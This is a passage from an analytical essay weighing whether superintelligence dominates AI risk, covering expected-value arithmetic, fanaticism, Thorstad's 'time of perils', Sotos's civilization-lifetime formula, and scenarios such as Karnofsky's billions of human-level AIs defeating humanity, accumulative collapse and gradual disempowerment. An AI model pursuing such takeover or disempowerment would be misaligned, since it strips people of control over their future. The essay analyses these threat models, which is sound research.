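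Gloor argues that if enough is at stake, people should start preparing as early as they can. Vinding agrees that high-stakes outcomes deserve preparation, but says people first need a clear idea of what those outcomes might look like and how likely they are. He thinks nobody should be very confident that they have found the best thing to work on.

### What one more project achieves

For choosing what to work on, the relevant quantity is the marginal value of work, meaning the improvement that people can expect from one more unit of effort:

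marginal value of work = change in probability per unit of effort × value at stake

The unit could be a year of someone's time or a million dollars. In the invented example, the present harm is equivalent to losing 100,000 lives, so a project that removes 1% of it gains 1,000. For superintelligence, the outcomes differ by 8 billion lives, and there is a 50% chance that people build it. If a project lowers the chance of disaster from superintelligence, once built, by x, it gains 0.5 × 8 billion × x lives. This equals 1,000 when x is 2.5 in ten million, which means lowering the chance of disaster from 5% to 4.999975%.

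The break-even point doesn't depend on the 5%. It would be the same if the chance of disaster were 50% or 0.1%. An estimate of the risk therefore doesn't show whether work on it is worthwhile, unless the size of the risk affects how easily people can reduce it.

How much one more project changes the probability depends on the problem's tractability and neglectedness. Tractability is how much progress more effort would bring. The wandering star has none. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already gets. It matters because people tend to do the easiest and most promising work first, so later work achieves less. Suppose that each doubling of total spending on a problem lowers the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The next doubling costs $10 million if the world spends $10 million on the problem, but $10 billion if it spends $10 billion, so each dollar achieves a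 thousandth as much in the second case.

So the marginal value of work on superintelligence can fall a lot while the stakes stay the same, because other people have started working on it. *Pascal's Wager is defined by low probabilities not by large payoffs* argues that if friendly AI has a serious chance of saving the world, humanity should put a lot of effort into it, and an individual who sees that nobody is doing so should put in more. But neglect can also be a sign that nobody knows how to make progress on a problem.

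The formula also leaves out what could be lost by working on AI safety, which a fair comparison has to subtract. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that money for AI safety could have gone to people who are starving now, and that excessive caution could delay a friendly superintelligence that would end famine and cancer.

### Whether anyone could know

Nobody could observe the difference between a 5% chance of disaster and a 4.999975% chance. If no disaster happens, people won't learn which projects helped to prevent it, or whether there was ever anything to prevent. A commenter on *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* contrasts this with cancer research, where real breakthroughs come every year. In AI safety, the commenter says, it is harder to make a difference and harder to know whether you have. Researchers can measure smaller things, such as how often a monitoring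 program catches a cheating model, but they can only guess how much such results change the probability of disaster.

The alternative is to start from the total and divide. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks what would happen if everyone on Earth spent all their working hours for the next thousand years on making sure that humanity survives those years. He thinks it very safe to assume that this would raise the probability of survival by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours available, or two trillionths of the total, so he credits it with two trillionths of the one point. He also works out what two published estimates imply:

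| Assumption | Fall in risk for $1 million |
|---|---|
| All human labour for 1,000 years lowers the risk by one percentage point | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| $250 billion lowers the risk of extinction from biotechnology by 1% of its present level | between 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| $100 billion lowers the total risk of extinction by one percentage point | 10⁻⁷ |

None of these figures is specifically about AI, and Tarsney warns against taking any of them too seriously. He considers the first far too pessimistic, because early money should achieve more than the average. But the range is wide enough to change the conclusion. The project in the invented example has to lower the overall risk by 1.25 in ten million, since there is only a 50% chance that superintelligence comes. This costs $1.25 million at the most optimistic rate in the table and $6.25 trillion at the most pessimistic. Tarsney uses a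 figure of about $3,000 for saving a life with vitamin A supplements, so saving 1,000 lives costs $3 million. With the same value at stake, work on superintelligence could therefore be a better buy than vitamins or about two million times worse.

An effort could also make things worse. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of lowering the probability of disaster by one in a million, and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is only two in a hundred million, less than a tenth of what the project needs to break even. Large stakes alone can't justify a project that is nearly as likely to do harm as good, because they multiply the harm as well as the benefit.

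Work on superintelligence may still be a good choice. Someone with a specific reason to think a project would help, such as a flaw it would fix in a system that people are about to deploy, may reasonably believe that it meets a threshold of 2.5 in ten million. But that reason has to come from the details of the project.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Some people think it is a mistake to act on a chance of 2.5 in ten million, or one in four million, however much is at stake. Yudkowsky himself invented the best-known example, which he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you give him five dollars. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain he is lying, and he can always name a number of victims large enough to outweigh your doubts. If you go by expected value, you have to pay. Yudkowsky meant this as an example of reasoning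 gone wrong.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives a version without a criminal. You have $2,000 to donate. One charity will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to run computations on positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, people might use positronium to run happy minds forever, so your donation has a tiny chance of bringing about infinitely many blissful lives. The second charity has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

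The same reasoning works with finite benefits. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, some finite benefit is large enough that having that probability of getting it is better than the guarantee. Most people find this absurd. Some philosophers avoid it by ignoring probabilities below a threshold, and many economists avoid it by capping how much an outcome can count.

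Wilkinson argues that the ways of avoiding fanaticism are worse than accepting it. In one of his arguments, you can exchange the certainty of saving one life for a 99% chance of saving ten. Most people would accept. You can then give up another 1% of your remaining chance to multiply the number of lives by ten again. After about 2,750 such trades, you have a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a colossal number of people. Anyone who dislikes this result has to refuse one of the trades, although each looks about as good as the one before.

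A ceiling that total value can approach but never reach creates a different problem, because each extra good life adds less when there have already been many others. To choose between two charities today, you might need to find out how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson defends this argument against its critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the 2022 paper describes a further difficulty. If you reject fanaticism but think that multiplying every payoff by the same number shouldn't change which option is better, you must sometimes prefer a minuscule benefit to a vast one because the minuscule benefit is very slightly more likely.

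Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when the fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000.

These arguments show that every rule for tiny probabilities has consequences that are hard to accept. They are a less persuasive reason to fund positronium research, since anyone who finds that conclusion incredible can treat it as evidence against one of the premises. According to a *Summary* of his paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney has suggested a middle position called permissivism. On this view, rationality doesn't settle how to rank a tiny chance of something vast against a modest certainty, and people may choose either.

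*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that work on superintelligence isn't this sort of gamble, because people in AI safety give probabilities of extinction like 10%, 20% or 50%, and people act on chances of 10% all the time. Nobody tells its author that the chance is one in a sextillion but the future is so big that it matters anyway.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks that AI researchers worry about a remote possibility. But as *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026) points out, it doesn't address the probability in the marginal-value formula. Your decision depends on the chance that *you* will prevent the disaster. Suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and a stranger in an alley promises to deflect it in exchange for your wallet. The danger is serious, but the offer is still a Pascal's mugging because the stranger is very unlikely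 to be able to deflect the asteroid.

A commenter replied that the comparison fails if many small contributions add up to a large one. In the invented example, 40,000 projects that each lower the chance of disaster by 2.5 in ten million would together lower it from 5% to 4%, if their effects add. Paying 40,000 muggers doesn't help in this way, because the payments all depend on the same incredible story. Voting is like the projects. One vote almost never decides a national election, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody has a good reason to vote. So something is a mugging only if the individual chance is small and the joint effort is also nearly hopeless.

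Some people who give great weight to the far future would still limit their reliance on expected-value calculations. Jenner wrote in an online debate that he would probably throw out such calculations if people had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe and humanity would very likely die out within a few centuries anyway.

The objection is stronger against larger estimates of the stakes. Counting 10¹⁶ future lives lowers the break-even point for the invented project from 2.5 in ten million to 2 in ten trillion. Almost any project, including one that has nothing to do with AI, could claim an effect of that size, and no evidence could refute the claim. An argument for working on superintelligence is much more convincing if it still holds when counting only the 8 billion people now alive.

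### Effects that wash out

The larger figures also assume that what people do now will still make a difference in millions of years, but most actions won't. For example, a later government may repeal a good law, or might have passed the same law ten years later anyway. Tarsney asks whether this loss of influence over time could offset the enormous size of the future.

He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equivalent to a year of life in full health. Work on existential risk would slightly raise the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years. Even if it succeeds, the difference may not last. Another catastrophe might destroy civilization anyway, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and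 taken its place.

Suppose that such events happen at an average rate of r a year. The probability that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), which shrinks steadily towards zero. If humanity never leaves the Solar System, the expected value of the work is roughly

p × v / r

where p is the change in the probability of survival and v is the value of civilization per year. The average time before something wipes out the difference is 1/r. Tarsney uses his pessimistic p of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and assumes that civilization produces 6 billion QALYs a year. The work then gains only 0.00012 QALYs for each year that its effect lasts, and it takes about 83 million years to catch up with public health.

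Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumptions | How long the effect must last on average to match public health |
|---|---|
| Humanity stays in the Solar System, p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 83 million years |
| Humanity settles the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 7,400 years |
| Humanity stays in the Solar System but produces 100 times as much value a year, p = 10⁻¹⁰ | about 170 years |

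Space settlement makes such a difference because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the time spent travelling. An effect that lasts twice as long can therefore be worth far more than twice as much.

Tarsney thinks it is a mistake to pick one row, because nobody knows which is right. He suggests giving space settlement at least a one in a thousand chance and, if it happens, giving at least a one in a thousand chance to a future so stable that events of this kind come no more than once in a million years. With those probabilities, the work on existential risk is worth at least 47 times as much as public health, even if all the other assumptions are pessimistic.

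But almost all of that value comes from a one-in-a-million scenario, in which the $1 million has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making the difference. The overall probability of success is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Tarsney concludes that longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future, survives his challenge if one is willing to maximise expected value however small the probabilities. On some reasonable views about the world, it survives only because of tiny probabilities. So a defender who answers the objection about fading effects this way faces the objection about fanaticism again. A defender who is more optimistic about p, stability and space settlement has less of this problem.

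Two of Tarsney's other points bear on Yudkowsky's concern with a machine's goals. Tarsney expects the effects of reforming institutions and values to fade faster than those of preventing extinction, because later generations can undo the reforms or would have made them anyway. He also notes that a surviving civilization could drift between good and bad states. Preserving it might then have an expected value near zero, although he thinks an exact balance would be an unlikely coincidence. Getting a superintelligence's goals right would have exceptionally lasting effects if the machine kept those goals and stayed in power, but the effects might fade like those of any other reform if people or rival machines could later replace those goals.

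The challenge hardly affects the break-even sum for people now alive. Any benefit to them will come within about a century, so an effect doesn't have to last long to reach them.

### If the danger never passes

Many people who want to reduce existential risk say both that the risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) shows that these two claims usually conflict, even though they seem to support each other.

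His simplest model has a constant risk of extinction, r, in every century, and a constant value, v, for each century that humanity survives. Let W be the expected value of the whole future. With probability 1 − r, humanity survives this century, gains v, and then faces the same prospects as before, which are worth W. Therefore

W = (1 − r)(v + W)

and solving for W gives

W = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only 4v, or four centuries like this one, but at 0.1% it is worth 999v.

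Now suppose that someone removes this century's risk entirely but can't affect the risk in later centuries. Humanity is certain to gain v and then has a future worth W, so the total rises from W to v + W. The gain is v, whatever the risk was. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove but less future to save, because a later century is more likely to bring the end, and these two effects cancel exactly. By the same reasoning, removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains fv.

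Pessimism about risk makes each percentage point of risk reduction worth less. If v is the value of this century, lowering this century's risk by one point gains 0.05v if the risk starts at 20%, but 0.5v if it starts at 2%. More ambitious assumptions don't raise the gains much for a pessimist. At 20% risk, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century gains only five-ninths of v. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 4.5v at the same 20% risk.

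This problem is serious for the astronomical figures but much less so for the ordinary case. With 8 billion people alive at a time, each living for 80 years, a century contains 10 billion lives. If v is 10 billion lives, a project that removes one ten-millionth of this century's risk gains 1,000 lives. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be cost-effective for people alive today, and says his arguments do little to challenge that view.

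The result changes completely if the risk falls after this century and stays low. Let s be the risk in each later century. Surviving this one is then worth v plus a future of v(1 − s)/s, which comes to v/s. Removing this century's risk raises the probability of survival by r, so the gain is v × r/s. If this century's risk is 20%, the gain is:

| Risk in each later century | Gain from removing this century's risk |
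|---|---|
| 20% | v |
| 1% | 20v |
| 0.1% | 200v |
| 0.01% | 2,000v |

In this version, a higher risk now makes the work more valuable, as most people would expect. Thorstad calls the idea that the danger is temporary the "time of perils" hypothesis, and he stresses that the dangerous period also has to be short. If the risk is 20% a century and eventually falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 16v when the danger lasts two centuries, but only 0.1v when it lasts fifty. (The paper's prose gives 160 for the first figure, but its formula and table give 16.) He compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should spend a lot on staying alive, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time left.

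Thorstad then examines three reasons to expect a lasting fall in risk. The first is that humanity will become wiser, but he finds no detailed account of how wisdom would reduce the risk by the necessary factor of hundreds or thousands. The second is that societies should spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them. He objects that the main dangers come from new technology, and that each country would prefer to let others pay. The third is that people will settle other planets. This would help against asteroids, but he doubts that a small settlement on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth.

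He leaves out a fourth reason, that AI itself might end the danger, because the question is too large for the paper. It is the most important one for superintelligence. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, distinguishes risks that last as long as people are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from risks that come with a transition. Humanity may face the danger of building the first superintelligence only once. If it goes well, a benign superintelligence without rivals might also protect people from the other risks. The reply gives a 5% or 10% probability to something making humanity safe for the long term. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author said it was a subjective judgement.

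Even a rough guess like this can greatly change the expected value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. The expected gain from removing this century's risk is 0.1 × 200v + 0.9 × v, or about 21v. Thorstad's model is therefore right if the danger is certain never to pass, but someone who is unsure about that should value the work at considerably more than v.

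Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives on Earth covers ten million centuries, so the existential risk in each later century would have to be about one in ten million. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Thorstad cites, puts the risk from natural causes alone at about one in ten thousand a century. A superintelligence that did no harm would still leave that natural risk in place. To reach Bostrom's figure, it would have to prevent asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes, stop people and other machines from creating new dangers, and keep doing so for a billion years. Anyone who uses the astronomical figures to rank superintelligence first therefore assumes the strongest form of the scaling claim, that an extremely powerful mind could make almost anything it wanted happen.

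## Can weaker AI systems carry stakes as large?

If an engineered pandemic killed everyone on Earth, people would lose as much as if a superintelligence had killed them. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, argues that weaker software in human hands is the more urgent danger and that superintelligence is at most a secondary concern. Other writers describe how AI systems no cleverer than people could take control of the future from humanity, through sheer numbers or by slowly making people unnecessary.

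### Savants

Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, divides any threat into a central system, which does the thinking, and peripheral systems, which act on the world. Weapons, laboratories and computer networks are peripheral systems, and so are words, since a pamphlet can help start a revolution. A superintelligence without any peripheral systems would be harmless, like a conscious but completely paralysed patient. Sotos says that Stalin couldn't have had a million people killed in two years from Switzerland, without the Soviet security apparatus. But a powerful peripheral system needs very little intelligence behind it to be dangerous. An asteroid has none, and snakes, which have little, kill about 100,000 people a year.

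Some peripheral systems that could end civilization already exist, and people control them. Sotos therefore expects malicious people, helped by what he calls savants, to misuse them before any superintelligence can. A savant is software, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold, that greatly exceeds human performance in only one or a few domains. He says savants must come before superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to excel in nearly every domain, including theirs.

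That doesn't quite follow, since one general system could become excellent at everything at about the same time. The language models of 2026 also fit neither category well, since they are much broader than a protein-folding program but not superintelligent. Sotos's practical point is that some dangerous abilities will probably be available to people before anyone builds a superintelligence, and that doesn't depend on the categories.

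He worries most about biotechnology. By his count, only two people could start a global nuclear catastrophe on their own, whereas many people have advanced biological training. He thinks better software will also let others do work that now requires an expert. He expects defence to lag behind attack, because defenders have to cover every weakness and an attacker needs to find only one.

### A formula for the life of a civilization

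Sotos tries to calculate how much danger a superintelligence would add. Suppose that N people or machines are able to end civilization, that they act independently, and that each has a probability P of doing it in any given year. Civilization gets through one year only if none of them does it, which has a probability of (1 − P)^N. The probability of getting through y years is (1 − P)^(N × y). Setting this equal to one half and solving for y gives the median lifetime, the time by which there is an even chance that civilization has ended:

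median lifetime = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

If 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median is 231 years, and one more biologist shortens it by 28 days. Sotos concludes that the world's first superintelligence could matter no more than the 3,001st biologist. He says that even a machine 100 times as dangerous as a biologist would be "hardly a newsworthy event", although by his formula it would shorten the median by about seven and a half years.

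He also considers a far more dangerous machine. In a 2008 survey, researchers on existential risk gave a 5% chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100. To be generous to his opponents, Sotos raises this to a 5% chance *per year* of ending civilization. The machine is then as dangerous as 50,000 of his biologists. He doesn't work out what this does to the median in his example, but the formula needs only a small change. With actors of different kinds, N × ln(1 − P) becomes a sum with one term for each kind:

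| People who could end civilization, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year | Median lifetime | Loss from adding one more such person | Median lifetime after adding a machine with a 5% chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | about 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 7 hours | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | just under 4 years | 11 minutes | 3 years |

In the first row, the machine removes 94% of civilization's median lifetime. Superintelligence looks unimportant in Sotos's example only because he assumes it is no more dangerous than one biologist. The machine matters much less in the last row, where the number of people is his count of those who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Sotos replies to the case of the 5% machine that 50,000 people with the power to end civilization are a nearer and likelier prospect than software that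 would try to kill everyone. That may be true, but it is a forecast about biotechnology, and the formula provides no evidence for it.

The one-in-a-million figure is also an assumption. Sotos thinks it is probably too low, but he has no data on how often a biologist would choose to end civilization. If the chance is one in a billion, 3,000 biologists give a median of 231,000 years, and adding the 5% machine cuts this to less than 14 years. But if we spread the survey's 5% over the 92 years it covered, the machine only shortens the original 231 years to about 195. Civilization's survival for more than five years since Sotos published his paper doesn't help much to choose between these numbers, because there was about a 39% chance of it even with 180,000 dangerous people.

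A single unusually dangerous actor, human or machine, can largely determine how long civilization lasts. In another of Sotos's examples, 2,755 people and families are rich enough to pay for a civilization-ending project. If each has a one-in-a-million annual chance of causing a catastrophe, civilization's median lifetime is 251 years, but it falls to 4.2 years if one of them has a 15% annual chance.

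Sotos also points out that the more risk people already pose, the less a superintelligence can add. If people already have a 99% chance of ending civilization within 20 years, a superintelligence can add at most one percentage point. This is correct, but his 3,000 biologists have only about a 6% chance of doing so in that time, so a machine could still add up to about 94 points.

If Sotos's baseline is right, his 3,000 biologists would have a 26% chance of ending civilization within a century. If that meant the death of all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be about 2 billion lives, ten times the expected loss from superintelligence in the earlier invented example. The expected loss would actually be lower, because Sotos's definition of collapse includes a severe loss of technology that people could survive. But nobody can say that most of the *danger* comes from superintelligence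 without estimating how much harm people could do with weaker tools.

The formula counts only destruction. A machine that kept everyone alive but powerless forever would leave the median lifetime unchanged. So would one that cured every disease, though it would make civilization better while it lasted. A machine that protected people from each other could lengthen the median. If it stopped nine out of ten attempts to end civilization, for example, the original 231 years would become about 2,310. Sotos mentions building a benevolent superintelligence for protection but rejects the idea as hubris, comparing it to building God. It may be hubris, but Yudkowsky's claim is about the whole difference between good and bad outcomes, and Sotos leaves out the good ones.

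Sotos's practical advice is better than his arithmetic. He recommends assuming the worst about whoever might be in control and limiting the damage that weapons, laboratories and networks can do, much as the United States has tried to make its nuclear weapons impossible to launch without authorization. Such limits work against people and machines. They might even work against a superintelligence for a while, because even a very clever plan may need physical things that take time to make. They are less likely to work against weapons that nobody has thought of yet, and Sotos lists new inventions among the means a malevolent superintelligence could use.

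### Human-level AI in very large numbers

Sotos's savants need a malicious person to direct them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky considers machines that act for themselves. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, if for whatever reason they had that goal. He summarizes the usual argument that a superintelligence could do this, then gives a version that doesn't require superintelligence. Karnofsky thinks that if machines with human-like skills wanted to disempower humanity, and there were about as many of them as there are people, that would already be "a civilization-level problem". In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he discussed a world with enough hardware to run tens or hundreds of billions of them, where most of the thinking on Earth would take place in machines.

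Amodei says in *The Adolescence of Technology* that developers could use the hardware that trained a powerful model to run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as 10 million people, and five million copies at a hundred times would match 500 million. The copies also wouldn't need to sleep, so they could work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as a person who works 40. Amodei has in mind systems that are cleverer than most people, but this arithmetic doesn't depend on how clever they are.

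The number of weaker systems also affects whether most of the impact comes from superintelligence. In the earlier comparison, one superintelligence had 99% of the total impact alongside 10,000 ordinary AI systems, if impact grew with the square of cognitive power. Alongside a billion ordinary systems, it would have only 0.1%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the owners of a superintelligence could copy it too. But it shows that steeply increasing returns don't guarantee Yudkowsky's conclusion if there are enough weaker systems.

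Defenders of Yudkowsky could reply that a billion cooperating machines are what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence. This description seems fair if the copies share one goal and divide the work well, and in that case Karnofsky's scenario supports Yudkowsky's argument. It is much less fair if the machines belong to thousands of rival companies and governments that give them different goals. Calling every powerful population of machines a superintelligence would make the conclusion true by definition.

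Karnofsky's scenario also depends on the AI systems' goals. A billion AI systems might not follow a common plan, just as eight billion people never have. But copies of one model are far more alike than people are, so if one has a dangerous goal, the others probably do too. Thorstad asked whether a single superintelligence would have such a goal, and the same question applies to a large number of AI systems.

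A population of machines could also gain power without trying to defeat anyone. AI-run firms might outcompete all other firms by charging less, making decisions faster and copying their best employees, even if none of them could outthink the whole world. The owners might welcome this at first. But if most firms worked like this, most of the economy would run without the workers and managers who now have some influence over it.

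### Harms that accumulate

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources. An accumulative risk builds through many smaller disruptions, which gradually make society less resilient until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

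Suppose an attack on the power grid has a 1% chance of bringing down a healthy society, but a 10% chance of bringing down one where people no longer trust the government, the news or the banks. Nine-tenths of the danger to the second society comes from the loss of trust, which may have taken decades and had many causes. If that society did collapse, though, people would probably blame the attack.

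Kasirzadeh's own example is an imaginary world in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" scenario. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this world, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the wealth. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots break out, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

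This story involves no superintelligence. Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect each other, to explain how the harms combine. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads through connections to others, grows as one failure overloads the next part, and pushes the whole system past a threshold. In a decisive catastrophe, one machine affects everything directly, whereas in an accumulative one, each AI system affects only some parts of society and the effects reinforce each other. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on this distinction to argue that a model of AI risk by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne needs to include more of the mechanisms that could lead to catastrophe.

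One objection is that humanity has recovered from the collapse of civilizations before. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. But most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, so it is evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, not that the damage would be permanent. For the stakes to be as large as extinction, a collapse must also destroy people's ability to rebuild, and she doesn't explain how that would happen in her scenario, except perhaps through the wars at the end.

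Kasirzadeh gives no probability for the scenario, so we can't use it to compare the sizes of the accumulative and decisive risks. But if collapse can happen in this way, preventing it takes different work, because getting a superintelligence's goals right can't prevent a collapse that happens before one is built. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central, international control of the most advanced AI. For accumulative risks, she recommends many separate bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

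### Losing influence without a takeover

Society breaks down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but people could also lose their influence over a society that keeps running smoothly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without a sudden jump in what AI can do and without any AI system seeking power.

Economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more, which is that these institutions can't work without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour for more than a century. Companies have to offer what people want because people have the money, which they have largely because companies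 need their work.

Governments depend on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey, and they can refuse. The paper compares a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because its money doesn't come from them. Automating the police would also remove the chance that they refuse orders.

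Culture could change too. Until now, an idea that destroyed its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss most of what people read could keep such an idea going even with few human believers.

Gradual loss of control can happen without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officers in charge may fear an enemy that has automated its army. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one. It lists the competence of the AI systems involved as variable.

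Kulveit and colleagues expect that each institution would fail to protect people from changes in the others. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People would then have money to live on, but they would depend on the government for it, and the government would no longer need their taxes. They may have nothing to bargain with if a later government cuts the payments.

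The authors distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative kind, people remain comfortable or even get richer, but their share of influence over what happens shrinks. In the absolute kind, they struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land, energy and materials. Early prosperity doesn't rule out either. In a simplified model they present, wages rise while AI automates part of the work, then collapse before it can do all of it. Owning shares in AI companies might not protect people for long. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

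It is harder to say how bad relative disempowerment would be. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's life gets worse. Someone who cares mainly about welfare could disagree, at least while people stay comfortable. Absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, and some researchers think this is likely. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch's estimate of an additional 50% chance that humanity dies out because it gradually gives up control after human-level AI is developed.

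Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In their scenarios, he says, feedback only makes things worse. When citizens in Kasirzadeh's resist surveillance, for instance, governments respond with more of it. Jedlička thinks people would notice what was happening, form movements and fight over it. He borrows a comparison from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people still decide whether to go through it.

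He also argues that expectations about AI can cause upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a false rumour about a bank can cause a real collapse if enough customers withdraw their money. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". It could happen without superintelligence if enough people believed that superintelligence was coming.

This criticism is partly fair. The company heads and politicians who spoke out against a handover to AI in November 2026 are an example of opposition that the gradual scenarios mostly leave out. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that companies would use their growing economic power to influence laws and public opinion, and that countries which held back would fall behind. They also propose remedies, including limits on what AI systems may own or decide, and AI delegates that represent people's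 interests. Jedlička has given good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but not to think it impossible. If organised resistance could prevent it, the outcome is still open, and value depends on it.

Gradual disempowerment is a weaker counterexample to Yudkowsky than it first appears, because it requires AI that is a better alternative to people in almost every role. By the end of the process, the machines might well meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The scenario counts more strongly against Yudkowsky's view that value loading is the most important issue within superintelligence, because people could lose control of the future even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A company's AI would maximise the company's profits and a government's AI would keep the government in power. Yudkowsky could answer that machines with truly good goals would refuse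 to take part or would warn people in time, but companies and governments would need a reason to buy such machines.

### What can wait for a superintelligence

A natural response to all these dangers is to concentrate on building an aligned superintelligence and then ask it to deal with the rest. The reasoning is that if alignment fails, the other problems won't matter, and if it succeeds, the superintelligence will be better at solving them than we are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) attributes a similar "all or nothing" view to several writers, including Yudkowsky, and argues against it.

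They expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring a century of technological progress within a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In that timeline, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and President Kennedy gets 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum over Cuba. People would still think and negotiate at their usual speed, so it would be as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

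MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, there is little point in spending more to search for drugs by hand, except to help people who need them before then. But some decisions can't wait, because they arise before a superintelligence can help, or because the chance to make them well will have gone by then.

| Decision | Wait for an aligned superintelligence? | Reason |
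|---|---|---|
| How to find more new drugs | Mostly yes | AI research would soon overtake the early work |
| How to govern nanotechnology and ways of changing human preferences | Mostly yes, though some people should gain expertise now | These technologies will probably arrive late |
| How to divide up other star systems | Yes, if countries first agree not to start settling them | A delay would leave time to get better advice |
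| How to stop a small group from seizing power with AI | No | The group could act before superintelligence exists, and would then control it |
| What the law says about autonomous weapons and resources in space | No | Early rules may last for decades |
| Who leads governments and AI companies | No | Replacing leaders can take years |
| Whether rival countries will share the benefits | No | The winner will have no reason to agree afterwards |

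The attempt to seize power shows most clearly why alignment isn't enough. A dictator with an obedient automated army wouldn't need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and the army wouldn't have to be superintelligent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a takeover could come earlier than one by AI alone, because AI could take over more easily with help from people who already have some power. If the people who seized power later built a superintelligence that did what they intended, it would serve them, and nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

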